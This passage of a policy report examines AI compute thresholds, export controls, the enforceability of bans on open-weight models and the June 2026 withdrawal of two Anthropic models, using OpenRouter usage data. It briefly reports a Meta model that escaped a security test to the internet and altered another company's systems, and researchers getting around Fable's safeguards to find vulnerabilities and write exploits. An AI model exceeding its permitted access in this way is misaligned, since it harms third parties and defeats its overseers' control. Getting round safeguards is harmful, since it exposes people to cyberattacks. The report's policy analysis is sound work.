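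One smuggling network could therefore have supplied enough chips to break the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill, though probably not enough to compete with the leading developers. There is no sign that all the chips went to one buyer. Using them together would also have required a suitable building, fast connections and skilled engineers. The case shows that determined buyers can get around export controls at some scale. But $160 million is much less than the billion dollars a year that SB 27 uses to identify the largest developers. Nobody knows how many other networks went undetected.

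Developers can also weaken the effect of export controls by doing more with the chips they have. Gomes points to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 despite severe American restrictions on chip exports to China. The company claimed that R1 could rival leading systems at a fraction of the cost. The controls may still have slowed DeepSeek down, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what it would have built with unlimited chips.

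Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had used several data centres to train its largest Gemini model. A rule based only on the size of each data centre could miss such a run, because every site might fall below the limit. Limiting the total operations in a run would still work, provided the developer reports honestly or inspectors can count its chips across all the sites. Google owned all the sites, so a regulator would have known whom to ask. A run divided among many unrelated owners would be much harder to trace, but the computers would have to exchange large amounts of data over slower connections. Volunteer groups have trained models this way, though the best-known of these models were far smaller than the leading ones.

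A third gap is that a developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each answer, since a model can often give better answers if it works on a problem for longer or makes several attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations takes only 10²⁴ when the model does more work at run time, which would put the training run well below the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill. These figures do not come from an experiment, so the real reduction could be much smaller and probably varies between tasks.

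None of the compute thresholds Ansari reviews, including the EU's, places any duty on this later use of compute. The extra computation has to be paid for with every answer, which limits how widely people can use it, but the price has been falling quickly. Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, found that the price of running a system as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024.

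Governments could also try to regulate the running of models. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that cloud providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. These methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very skilled. Ansari judged none of them adequate against a capable government that runs models itself.

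### What if another country continues?

The most common objection to a national training ban is that a rival will keep training advanced models. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America's lead over China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

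If American developers are six months ahead and stop for a year while Chinese developers continue at the same speed, the Americans will end the year six months behind. In practice, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they have about a fifth as much computing capacity as the United States and some train their models partly on the outputs of American ones (distillation). These constraints would probably weaken during a long pause, as China built more data centres and relied less on American models.

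This objection concerns superiority as well as safety, and the two concerns can lead to different policies. If the fear is that any superintelligence would escape human control, winning the race doesn't help, and even a temporary delay in the country with three-quarters of the chips could be worthwhile. A ban in one country could make matters worse, however, if the fear is that a hostile government will control the most powerful system. Many people have both fears, which may be why the same politicians call for restrictions and for an American lead.

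Governments can try to pressure other countries through trade. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data...*, the March bill would stop exports of advanced chips to any country that lacks laws protecting people from AI risks and protecting workers. The September bill would also make export controls part of an international effort to prevent superintelligence. A country that depends on imported chips could have a strong reason to pass such laws. The pressure is weaker on China, which already faces American chip controls and has built capable models anyway.

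LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes almost the reverse. The United States would give China equal access to the world's chips if China agreed to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build ever better AI, as part of a mutual slowdown. LawAI expects strong resistance because Chinese systems might catch up with American ones or overtake them, but it thinks any safety agreement probably requires accepting that risk. The two replies are compatible if the United States treats its controls as something to trade, but not if it wants to hold China back permanently, because China would then gain little by agreeing to slow down.

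A deal would also need verification, especially if China had more chips. Sanders compared the task with the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Gomes envisages an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors could probably find a secret 400-megawatt data centre but could easily miss a 4-megawatt one. An agreement that relied on inspections would work better with a high threshold, at least at first, or with a count of the chips each country had received. The political obstacle may be greater than the technical one. Trump told the United Nations in the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

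A writer known as danielms argues that governments can halt frontier development without banning open weights. Turning downloaded weights into a new frontier model requires another large training run, so a government could stop such runs while letting people keep and use every model they already have. Start-ups would keep their existing tools, and ordinary users would have little reason to break the law.

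Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar practical conclusion for different reasons. It argues that open weights probably cannot stay safe in the long run, but that an immediate ban is not worth the political effort because closed models are roughly six months ahead and should give some warning of danger. That warning would be lost if closed developers stopped training while others continued. Chinese laboratories publish many of the best open-weight models, so an American halt would leave them free to train and release stronger ones, which Americans could then download. danielms's argument is therefore strongest if the halt also covers China. Otherwise, the United States would have to choose between restricting new foreign weights and accepting that its ban had only delayed the capability.

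## Can governments stop models whose weights are already public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments cannot recall every copy. They can still act against companies that distribute the weights or rent out machines to run the model, and against people who use it. How much this achieves depends largely on the model's size and where those companies and people are.

### From upload to use

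Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is both powerful and very large. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face on July 27, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. A release ban in those eleven days could have kept the weights private, but only the Chinese government was in a position to impose one.

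After the upload, the US government could have ordered Hugging Face, an American company, to take the file down. Most people would then have stopped coming across it. But Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope could have continued to offer it, and everyone who had already downloaded it would still have had a complete working copy.

Governments can do least about copying. A 2.8-terabyte file fits on one hard drive and takes a little over six hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. The drive's owner can lend it to a friend or share the file over BitTorrent, which lets downloaders send pieces of a file to one another without a central server. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread over BitTorrent in March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers only. A court can order a known person to delete a copy, but Hugging Face's records would identify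 only people who downloaded the file there.

Some hosting companies load a model onto their own servers and sell access to it by name. A regulator can find them by reading their websites, and an order would end the service. Others rent out machines on which customers install whatever they like, and don't normally look at what is running. To enforce a ban, these companies would have to inspect their customers' files. They could compare each file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the fingerprints of banned models. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and a more thorough search would mean looking through the private data of customers such as banks and hospitals.

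At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, those chips rent for $70 an hour, or about $51,000 for a month of continuous use. That price keeps out most hobbyists, but a criminal group that needed the model for one evening could easily afford it, and renting 35 chips would not stand out as a large training run does. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. The only person a government can order to stop running one of those is the device's owner.

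Anyone who has the weights can also modify them, including by removing the safeguards the developer trained into the model. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If a regulator suppresses one modified version, the original and the other versions remain.

### What each legal tool can reach

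Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. Lawmakers have several tools, and each affects different people.

| Tool | Whom it restricts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Developers and chip sellers in the country that imposes it | Weights already published |
| Import ban | People and companies that bring in a foreign model | Private downloads that nobody detects |
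| Procurement ban | Government bodies and their suppliers | The rest of the market |
| Order to a platform or host | Companies that distribute the file or sell access to it | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Criminal penalty | Anyone the police can identify and arrest | Undetected users and users abroad |

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also raise the effect on digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. An order to American hosts could easily weaken other countries' control. For example, a Brazilian hospital that ran K3 on servers rented from Amazon might lose the model because of a decision made in Washington.

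**Export controls** work poorly on published weights. American export rules generally exempt technology that anyone can already obtain, since a licence would not keep it from anybody. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced controls on exporting weights but covered only closed models, as Just Security notes. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

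Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Two plausible ones are the moment before an American developer publishes a model and the supply of chips for training the next foreign model. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls on November 19 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of compute to companies based in China. The rule may delay K3's successors, but it doesn't affect K3.

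The Entity List has a similar limit. A listing restricts what others may supply to a company, and someone who downloads a published file supplies the company with nothing. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in January 2025, yet Uren recounts that Hugging Face openly ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware in July 2026. This suggests that a listing does not cut off American access to a laboratory's models, although Axios expected it would. Because Zhipu was already listed, Zhou's report that the government had listed no open-weight laboratory by mid-October 2026 can refer only to new listings over the copying of American models.

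Treasury sanctions can go further by forbidding Americans to do any business with a company. Sanctions on Moonshot would stop American payments for its hosted service. But the 1977 law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using free weights would probably argue that the exemption covers them too.

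Two older bills took different approaches. The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to require licences for exporting AI systems. The department might have used that power to stop an American developer from publishing weights, but not to keep Chinese models out. The bill lapsed in January 2025. That month Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill that would ban AI imports from China and exports to it, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. If downloading counts as importing, a student who put DeepSeek on a laptop would be committing a crime. Police would rarely find out about such a download, so the bill would probably affect mainly companies. It too will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

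Procurement bans are easier to enforce because a government can inspect its own computers and cancel contracts. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek technology from their IT systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Two pending proposals would extend such bans to products built on Chinese models. Zhou reports that the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted Chinese model, even if an American company wrote it. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would cover models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and "derivative models" substantially derived from them.

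The derivative clause is meant to stop suppliers from renaming a banned model. It would catch a supplier that lightly retrained Alibaba's Qwen and gave it an American name, if someone compared the two models' weights. It also covers distillation, which is much harder to prove because the new model may have an entirely different structure. An honest contractor could also struggle to show that none of its training data came from a Chinese model.

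### Are model weights protected speech?

A US ban on publishing weights would probably be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, while Mark and Scher think they probably aren't.

The closest precedents concern encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code was speech and that requiring a licence to export it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the court never settled the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

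That reasoning fits weights less well. People write and read source code, but an automated process sets the weights, and nobody can read an argument in a trillion numbers. A judge might therefore treat them as a machine part. But researchers publish weights to share their findings, and others learn from studying them, so a developer would have a serious case.

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove there that the film was unprotected. A similar rule for AI might give a testing agency 30 or 60 days to examine a model before it had to persuade a judge to block the release. Officials could not then block a release simply by failing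 to answer. But the agency might need longer to find a dangerous capability, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are public.

Rules about conduct or procurement are less open to a First Amendment challenge than a general ban on Chinese weights would be. A law against using an AI model to break into computers restricts what people do with the model, and a procurement rule limits only what the government buys. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In January 2025 the Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, mainly because the app collected data about its users. That concern applies to DeepSeek's hosted service, but much less to a downloaded model running on an American machine with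 no internet connection.

### Peng, MacCarthy and the comparison with gun laws

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that a ban on published weights would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. He says weights spread around the world "in minutes", and bad actors abroad would download them anyway.

Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, replies to Peng in the Tech Policy Press essay mentioned earlier, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He compares Peng's point to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and responds that many governments have banned guns anyway and made the public safer. He adds that only lawbreakers infringe copyright, yet no one thinks that is a reason to repeal copyright law. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would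 find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web.

MacCarthy is right to reject the slogan as a weak argument against bans in general. But guns and weights differ in a way that matters for enforcement. Someone has to manufacture each gun and carry it to the buyer, and each one the police seize is out of circulation. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and deleting one copy leaves the others. Copyright infringement is therefore a closer comparison. Copyright law has not removed pirated films from the internet, although it does keep them off the main streaming services.

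The comparison with guns still partly holds because models need hardware. Running K3 takes dozens of expensive chips, which factories produce in limited numbers and most users have to rent. MacCarthy relies on this when he argues that bad actors would need Hugging Face or a large American cloud company. The LLaMA leak shows that they can do without Hugging Face. They are more likely to need a cloud company, but it may not know what it is hosting, and a foreign one may not have to comply with a ban.

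The comparison also weakens as small models improve. Developers keep fitting the same abilities into fewer parameters, so a capability that needs 35 chips today may run on a desktop computer in a few years. Peng is largely right about capabilities that already run on a laptop. A ban would still keep them out of legitimate products, but it would do little to stop a determined criminal from using them.

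Peng and MacCarthy disagree less than they appear to. Peng is talking about bad actors abroad, and MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities and foreign users are the real enforcement problem. His solution is international cooperation, especially with China. He also calls a ban on open models as a category "a terrible idea" and would outlaw only dangerous models that had failed a safety assessment. That ban would burden legitimate users much less than the one Peng criticises, because they could switch to a model that had passed. It would reach the foreign criminals Peng has in mind only if other governments joined in.

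### The American dispute of summer 2026

The US government was considering action against Chinese developers before K3 appeared. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

K3 revived the idea of banning foreign open models. On July 20, Axios reported that parts of the administration were again seeking de facto bans, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, a response to a Wall Street Journal story from the same day, listed trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order among the measures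 under discussion.

By July 24, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". These threats were about theft as much as safety. A penalty for theft can work by hurting Moonshot's business, even if every copy of K3 stays in use. But such a penalty does little about dangerous capabilities, which remain in those copies regardless of who trained the model. Uren also doubted that distillation explained K3's performance, and quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who shared that doubt.

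The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), argues that open models let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Its signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 that month supports the point about defenders. After OpenAI's models had broken into its servers, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GLM 5.2 helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Developers of closed models could meet some of this need by giving vetted security teams less restricted access. Anthropic and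 OpenAI have programmes that do so, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

PPC Land counted 77 organisations behind the letter by July 27, and a later version lists more than 200. They include Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the four companies through which MacCarthy says a ban could be enforced. All four have a commercial interest in open models because the models bring them traffic or cloud customers. They would have to obey a law, but would probably fight it first and then interpret it narrowly.

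Amodei published his reply on July 27, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights. Some observers had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban that would protect its own sales. Amodei agreed that banning American companies from using Chinese models would shield American developers from competition, but said this had never been his goal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Besides mandatory safety tests, Anthropic wanted governments to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian states and stop industrial-scale distillation.

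All three measures would act mainly before a model is published, when a government has the most control. The limits on chips and distillation would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so critics had some reason to keep suspecting a commercial motive, though that does not make the measures wrong. It is harder to decide what to do about a foreign model that fails its test or whose developer never submits it.

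The government then seems to have exempted open models from testing. In August, MacCarthy wrote that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded them, and attributed this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. This is hard to reconcile with thezvi's July account, in which even open frontier models from American companies needed White House permission. The administration has published little about the programme, so the extent of the exemption is uncertain.

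MacCarthy illustrates the problem with two models from Meta. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet by mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would face less scrutiny than the closed model under the apparent exemption. Testing what a model can do without its safeguards is especially valuable before an open release. Supporters of the exemption say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. That is a fair objection to tests of how well a model refuses harmful requests, but not to tests of what it can do without safeguards.

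By early December 2026, the United States still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, and private citizens and most companies could legally download and run them. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, had urged the government to "regulate conduct, not code". The government has instead combined bans on its own use with pressure on the supply of future models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the new chip rule and American companies' defences against distillation. According to Zhou, Anthropic said its defences had cut the amount of model reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99%. David Sacks, an influential Trump adviser on AI, suggested such defences might make government action less urgent.

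The case for stronger action is also growing. In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example implies a five-month gap, within the four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July. So the gap may not have narrowed much, but the capabilities that become public after that delay are now far more dangerous.

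The report groups its recommendations under headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running". Both aims make sense if Chinese weights will stay in circulation. A good American open model would give companies a reason to switch without a ban, and better records would help them find and replace a Chinese model if someone discovered a flaw in it.

China's government could still stop developers from releasing the weights of new models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

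## What happened when two leading models were withdrawn in June 2026?

Closed models are much easier to withdraw than models with published weights. In June 2026, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models the same day. Usage figures from the following weeks are among the few pieces of direct evidence on displacement, but they are hard to interpret because a strong Chinese competitor was released at almost the same time.

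### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew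 both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

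Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its tests covered only what was in Amazon's report. Someone who broke Fable's safeguards more thoroughly might have got much more from it. But if the tests were sound, the order took away a popular product but not the capability that had alarmed the government.

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, writing that talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On June 30, he ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

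By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The order probably led to some safety concessions, but Anthropic might have fixed the flaw anyway once Amazon reported it.

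### Was access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

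Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view. Export rules can treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory needs only those answers for distillation. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the same rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a finished program, even though an expert could reverse-engineer its source code.

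Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the government lifted the order a week later. The department's theory is nearly the opposite of the one in China's draft export rules, which would not count API access as an export.

### The "voluntary framework"

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the order to Anthropic. The executive order asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days. The executive order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

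*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had set out the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. After June 12, every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market with a letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". OpenAI waited for permission to launch the model broadly, though no law required it to, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had granted it.

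Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but the argument also has support on the right. On the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the programme as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The comparison with licensing fits OpenAI's case well but Anthropic's less well, because Conner also suggests that the administration was punishing companies that did not comply with its requests. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government and others, so it does not seem to have refused to cooperate. That may worry developers more than a punishment for not cooperating would, because cooperation did not protect a model from sudden withdrawal.

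An ordinary licensing system would also publish its standards and let developers appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner asks which models it covers, who may read it and whether a developer can still share a model with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some tests have to be classified, but suggests a public threshold based on compute or capability so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing to obtain the framework, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

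Few of these critics object in principle to government power over releases. Conner concedes that another administration might have acted against the same models, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

### Where the traffic went

The best public evidence about users comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models from different developers. It publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis*, which is based on these figures, gives the following shares for June. The last column combines GLM, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

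| Week | Tokens counted | Anthropic | GLM | OpenAI | Five Chinese vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 66.8% |
| June 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 67.6% |
| June 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 67.2% |
| June 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's weekly volume fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the week it launched Fable to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Over the same period, the weekly volume of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to about 2.1 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share as the total grew, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, about 1 trillion more than it did.

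The table doesn't support the conclusion in *Quantitative Analysis* that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Even if all of Anthropic's missing trillion tokens had gone to GLM, they would explain only about half of GLM's growth. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion tokens over the same two weeks, and some of those may have come from Anthropic's customers. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent together lost more than nine percentage points of share, so much of GLM's growth could have come from users of other Chinese models. The five Chinese vendors' combined share was slightly lower at the end of June than before the order.

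The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on which week is used as the baseline. The week of June 9 included the excitement of Fable's launch. The week before, Anthropic had 19.1% of a smaller total, or about 4.6 trillion tokens, so it was handling a trillion more in late June than before the launch. Measured against that 19.1% share, its shortfall is only about 0.5 trillion. The loss could also be larger than a trillion, because Fable had been on sale for just three days and might have kept attracting users.

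The weekly table also wrongly puts GLM's starting point at zero. Daily figures in the same analysis show that an older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or roughly 0.4 trillion a week. Including that usage in the starting point would reduce GLM's gain to about 1.7 trillion.

Those daily figures are more informative than the weekly ones. Anthropic withdrew Fable on a Friday evening. If its users had rushed to GLM, traffic should have risen by Monday, June 15, but GLM handled only 50 billion tokens that day, less than usual. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. The new model therefore looks like the immediate cause of the increase, although losing Fable may have made people more eager to try it.

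### Why the counts differ

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* also uses OpenRouter data but gives much larger numbers. It reports 25 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the last week of June, 78% more than for American ones. That implies about 14 trillion for American models and a combined 39 trillion, compared with the 32 trillion in *Quantitative Analysis*.

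One reason is that *Quantitative Analysis* counts only prompt tokens, the text that users and their programs send, and not the text that models write back. It also seems to leave out some developers. The shares of the eight it lists add up to almost exactly 100% in the first half of June, leaving none for Moonshot or Alibaba. OpenRouter's own total for the week to June 15 was 47.1 trillion tokens, according to the Korean news site Digital Today, so the analysis covered only about three-fifths of the traffic. Nikkei's total may be lower than OpenRouter's because Nikkei compares only American and Chinese models.

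These differences matter little for comparisons within one set of figures, but mixing two sets can easily produce a false trend. Nikkei's headline also refers to American firms, while the 25 trillion tokens seem to include all of OpenRouter's customers. Nikkei reported that use of Chinese models had more than doubled since the end of May, which means it was below 12.5 trillion tokens then. Yet the five Chinese vendors in the table already had about 16 trillion in the week of June 2, even without counting the models' answers. If both sources are right, a large part of the surge came before the order.

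### Other reasons to switch

Nikkei reports that GLM-5.2, a new model, ranked fifth of about 500 in one set of practical tests. The TLDR AI newsletter's *Anthropic Fable shutdown, GLM-5.2, OpenRouter Fusion* (2026) covered both its release and Fable's withdrawal on June 15, so many developers would have read about the two on the same morning.

Price was probably the most important longer-term cause. GLM's price per token was an estimated one-twentieth to one-tenth of what Anthropic charged for its newest models, and several American companies had recently moved away from flat-rate subscriptions. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, shifted much of its work to GLM and Kimi and said in late June that this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Nikkei uses Coinbase as an example of the surge after the order, but attributes the company's switch to rising fees. OpenRouter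 also expects open models to keep growing because they are cheap and still powerful, according to a passage from its report quoted by Nikkei.

Chinese and other open models had also been gaining for months. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, another compilation of OpenRouter data, finds that closed models' share of tokens fell from 60% in March to 40% by mid-June. That is an average loss of about three percentage points every two weeks, roughly what Anthropic lost in the two weeks after the order. Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese models had overtaken American ones several times since February.

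Token counts can exaggerate such shifts. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so a customer who switched from GPT-5.5 would use far more tokens to do the same work. GLM's gains were small when measured in spending. At a twentieth of the price, its 2.1 trillion tokens would have cost about as much as 0.1 trillion of Anthropic's.

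The order could still have had a slower effect that two weeks of data would miss. Nikkei argues that the order made companies worry about losing an American model overnight. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, described the episode as a working "regulatory kill-switch". That fear gives companies a good reason to keep an open-weight model ready. This supports Gordon's prediction, days after the order, that open models would benefit, but so far the evidence is mostly what companies and commentators have said.

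Nobody broke the order by moving from Fable to GLM-5.2, because it restricted two Anthropic models and didn't change the legal status of any Chinese model. Users could also stay with Anthropic by going back to Claude Opus 4.8. The figures therefore show how people behave when they have plenty of legal substitutes. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would break the law if the government banned Chinese models, since the legal options would then usually cost more.

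### Data that would isolate the effect

OpenRouter could get much closer to an answer by tracking individual accounts. It could compare customers who used Fable between June 9 and June 12 with similar customers who had never tried it, and see which models each group used over the next three weeks. Both groups saw GLM-5.2 come out and faced the same prices, so if the Fable users moved to Chinese models much faster, the order would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because people who try a new model on its first day may be quicker to try the next one. Data on earlier GLM launches would help show how much traffic a new version normally attracts.

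OpenRouter's customers are unusual in that most are engineers, who can change models very easily. The venture capitalist Tunguz notes that open models still handle only a fraction of AI use overall. Anthropic's own records would be needed to learn whether people who used Fable through its app or bought access directly then cancelled, switched or used an older Claude model.

Customers who had left Fable only because it was unavailable should have come back when it returned on July 1. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models had 63% of American companies' tokens in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier, so there was no obvious rush back to American models. But some customers may have stayed away because Fable returned with a stricter filter, and because subscribers could spend only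 half their weekly allowance on it until July 7 and had to buy credits after that.

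## What did earlier bans on AI and other technologies do?

Three years before the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable, an Italian regulator forced OpenAI's ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks. Several research teams have since measured what Italian users did. Older bans on software, films and laboratory work lasted much longer and help explain why people obey some bans and evade others.

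### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

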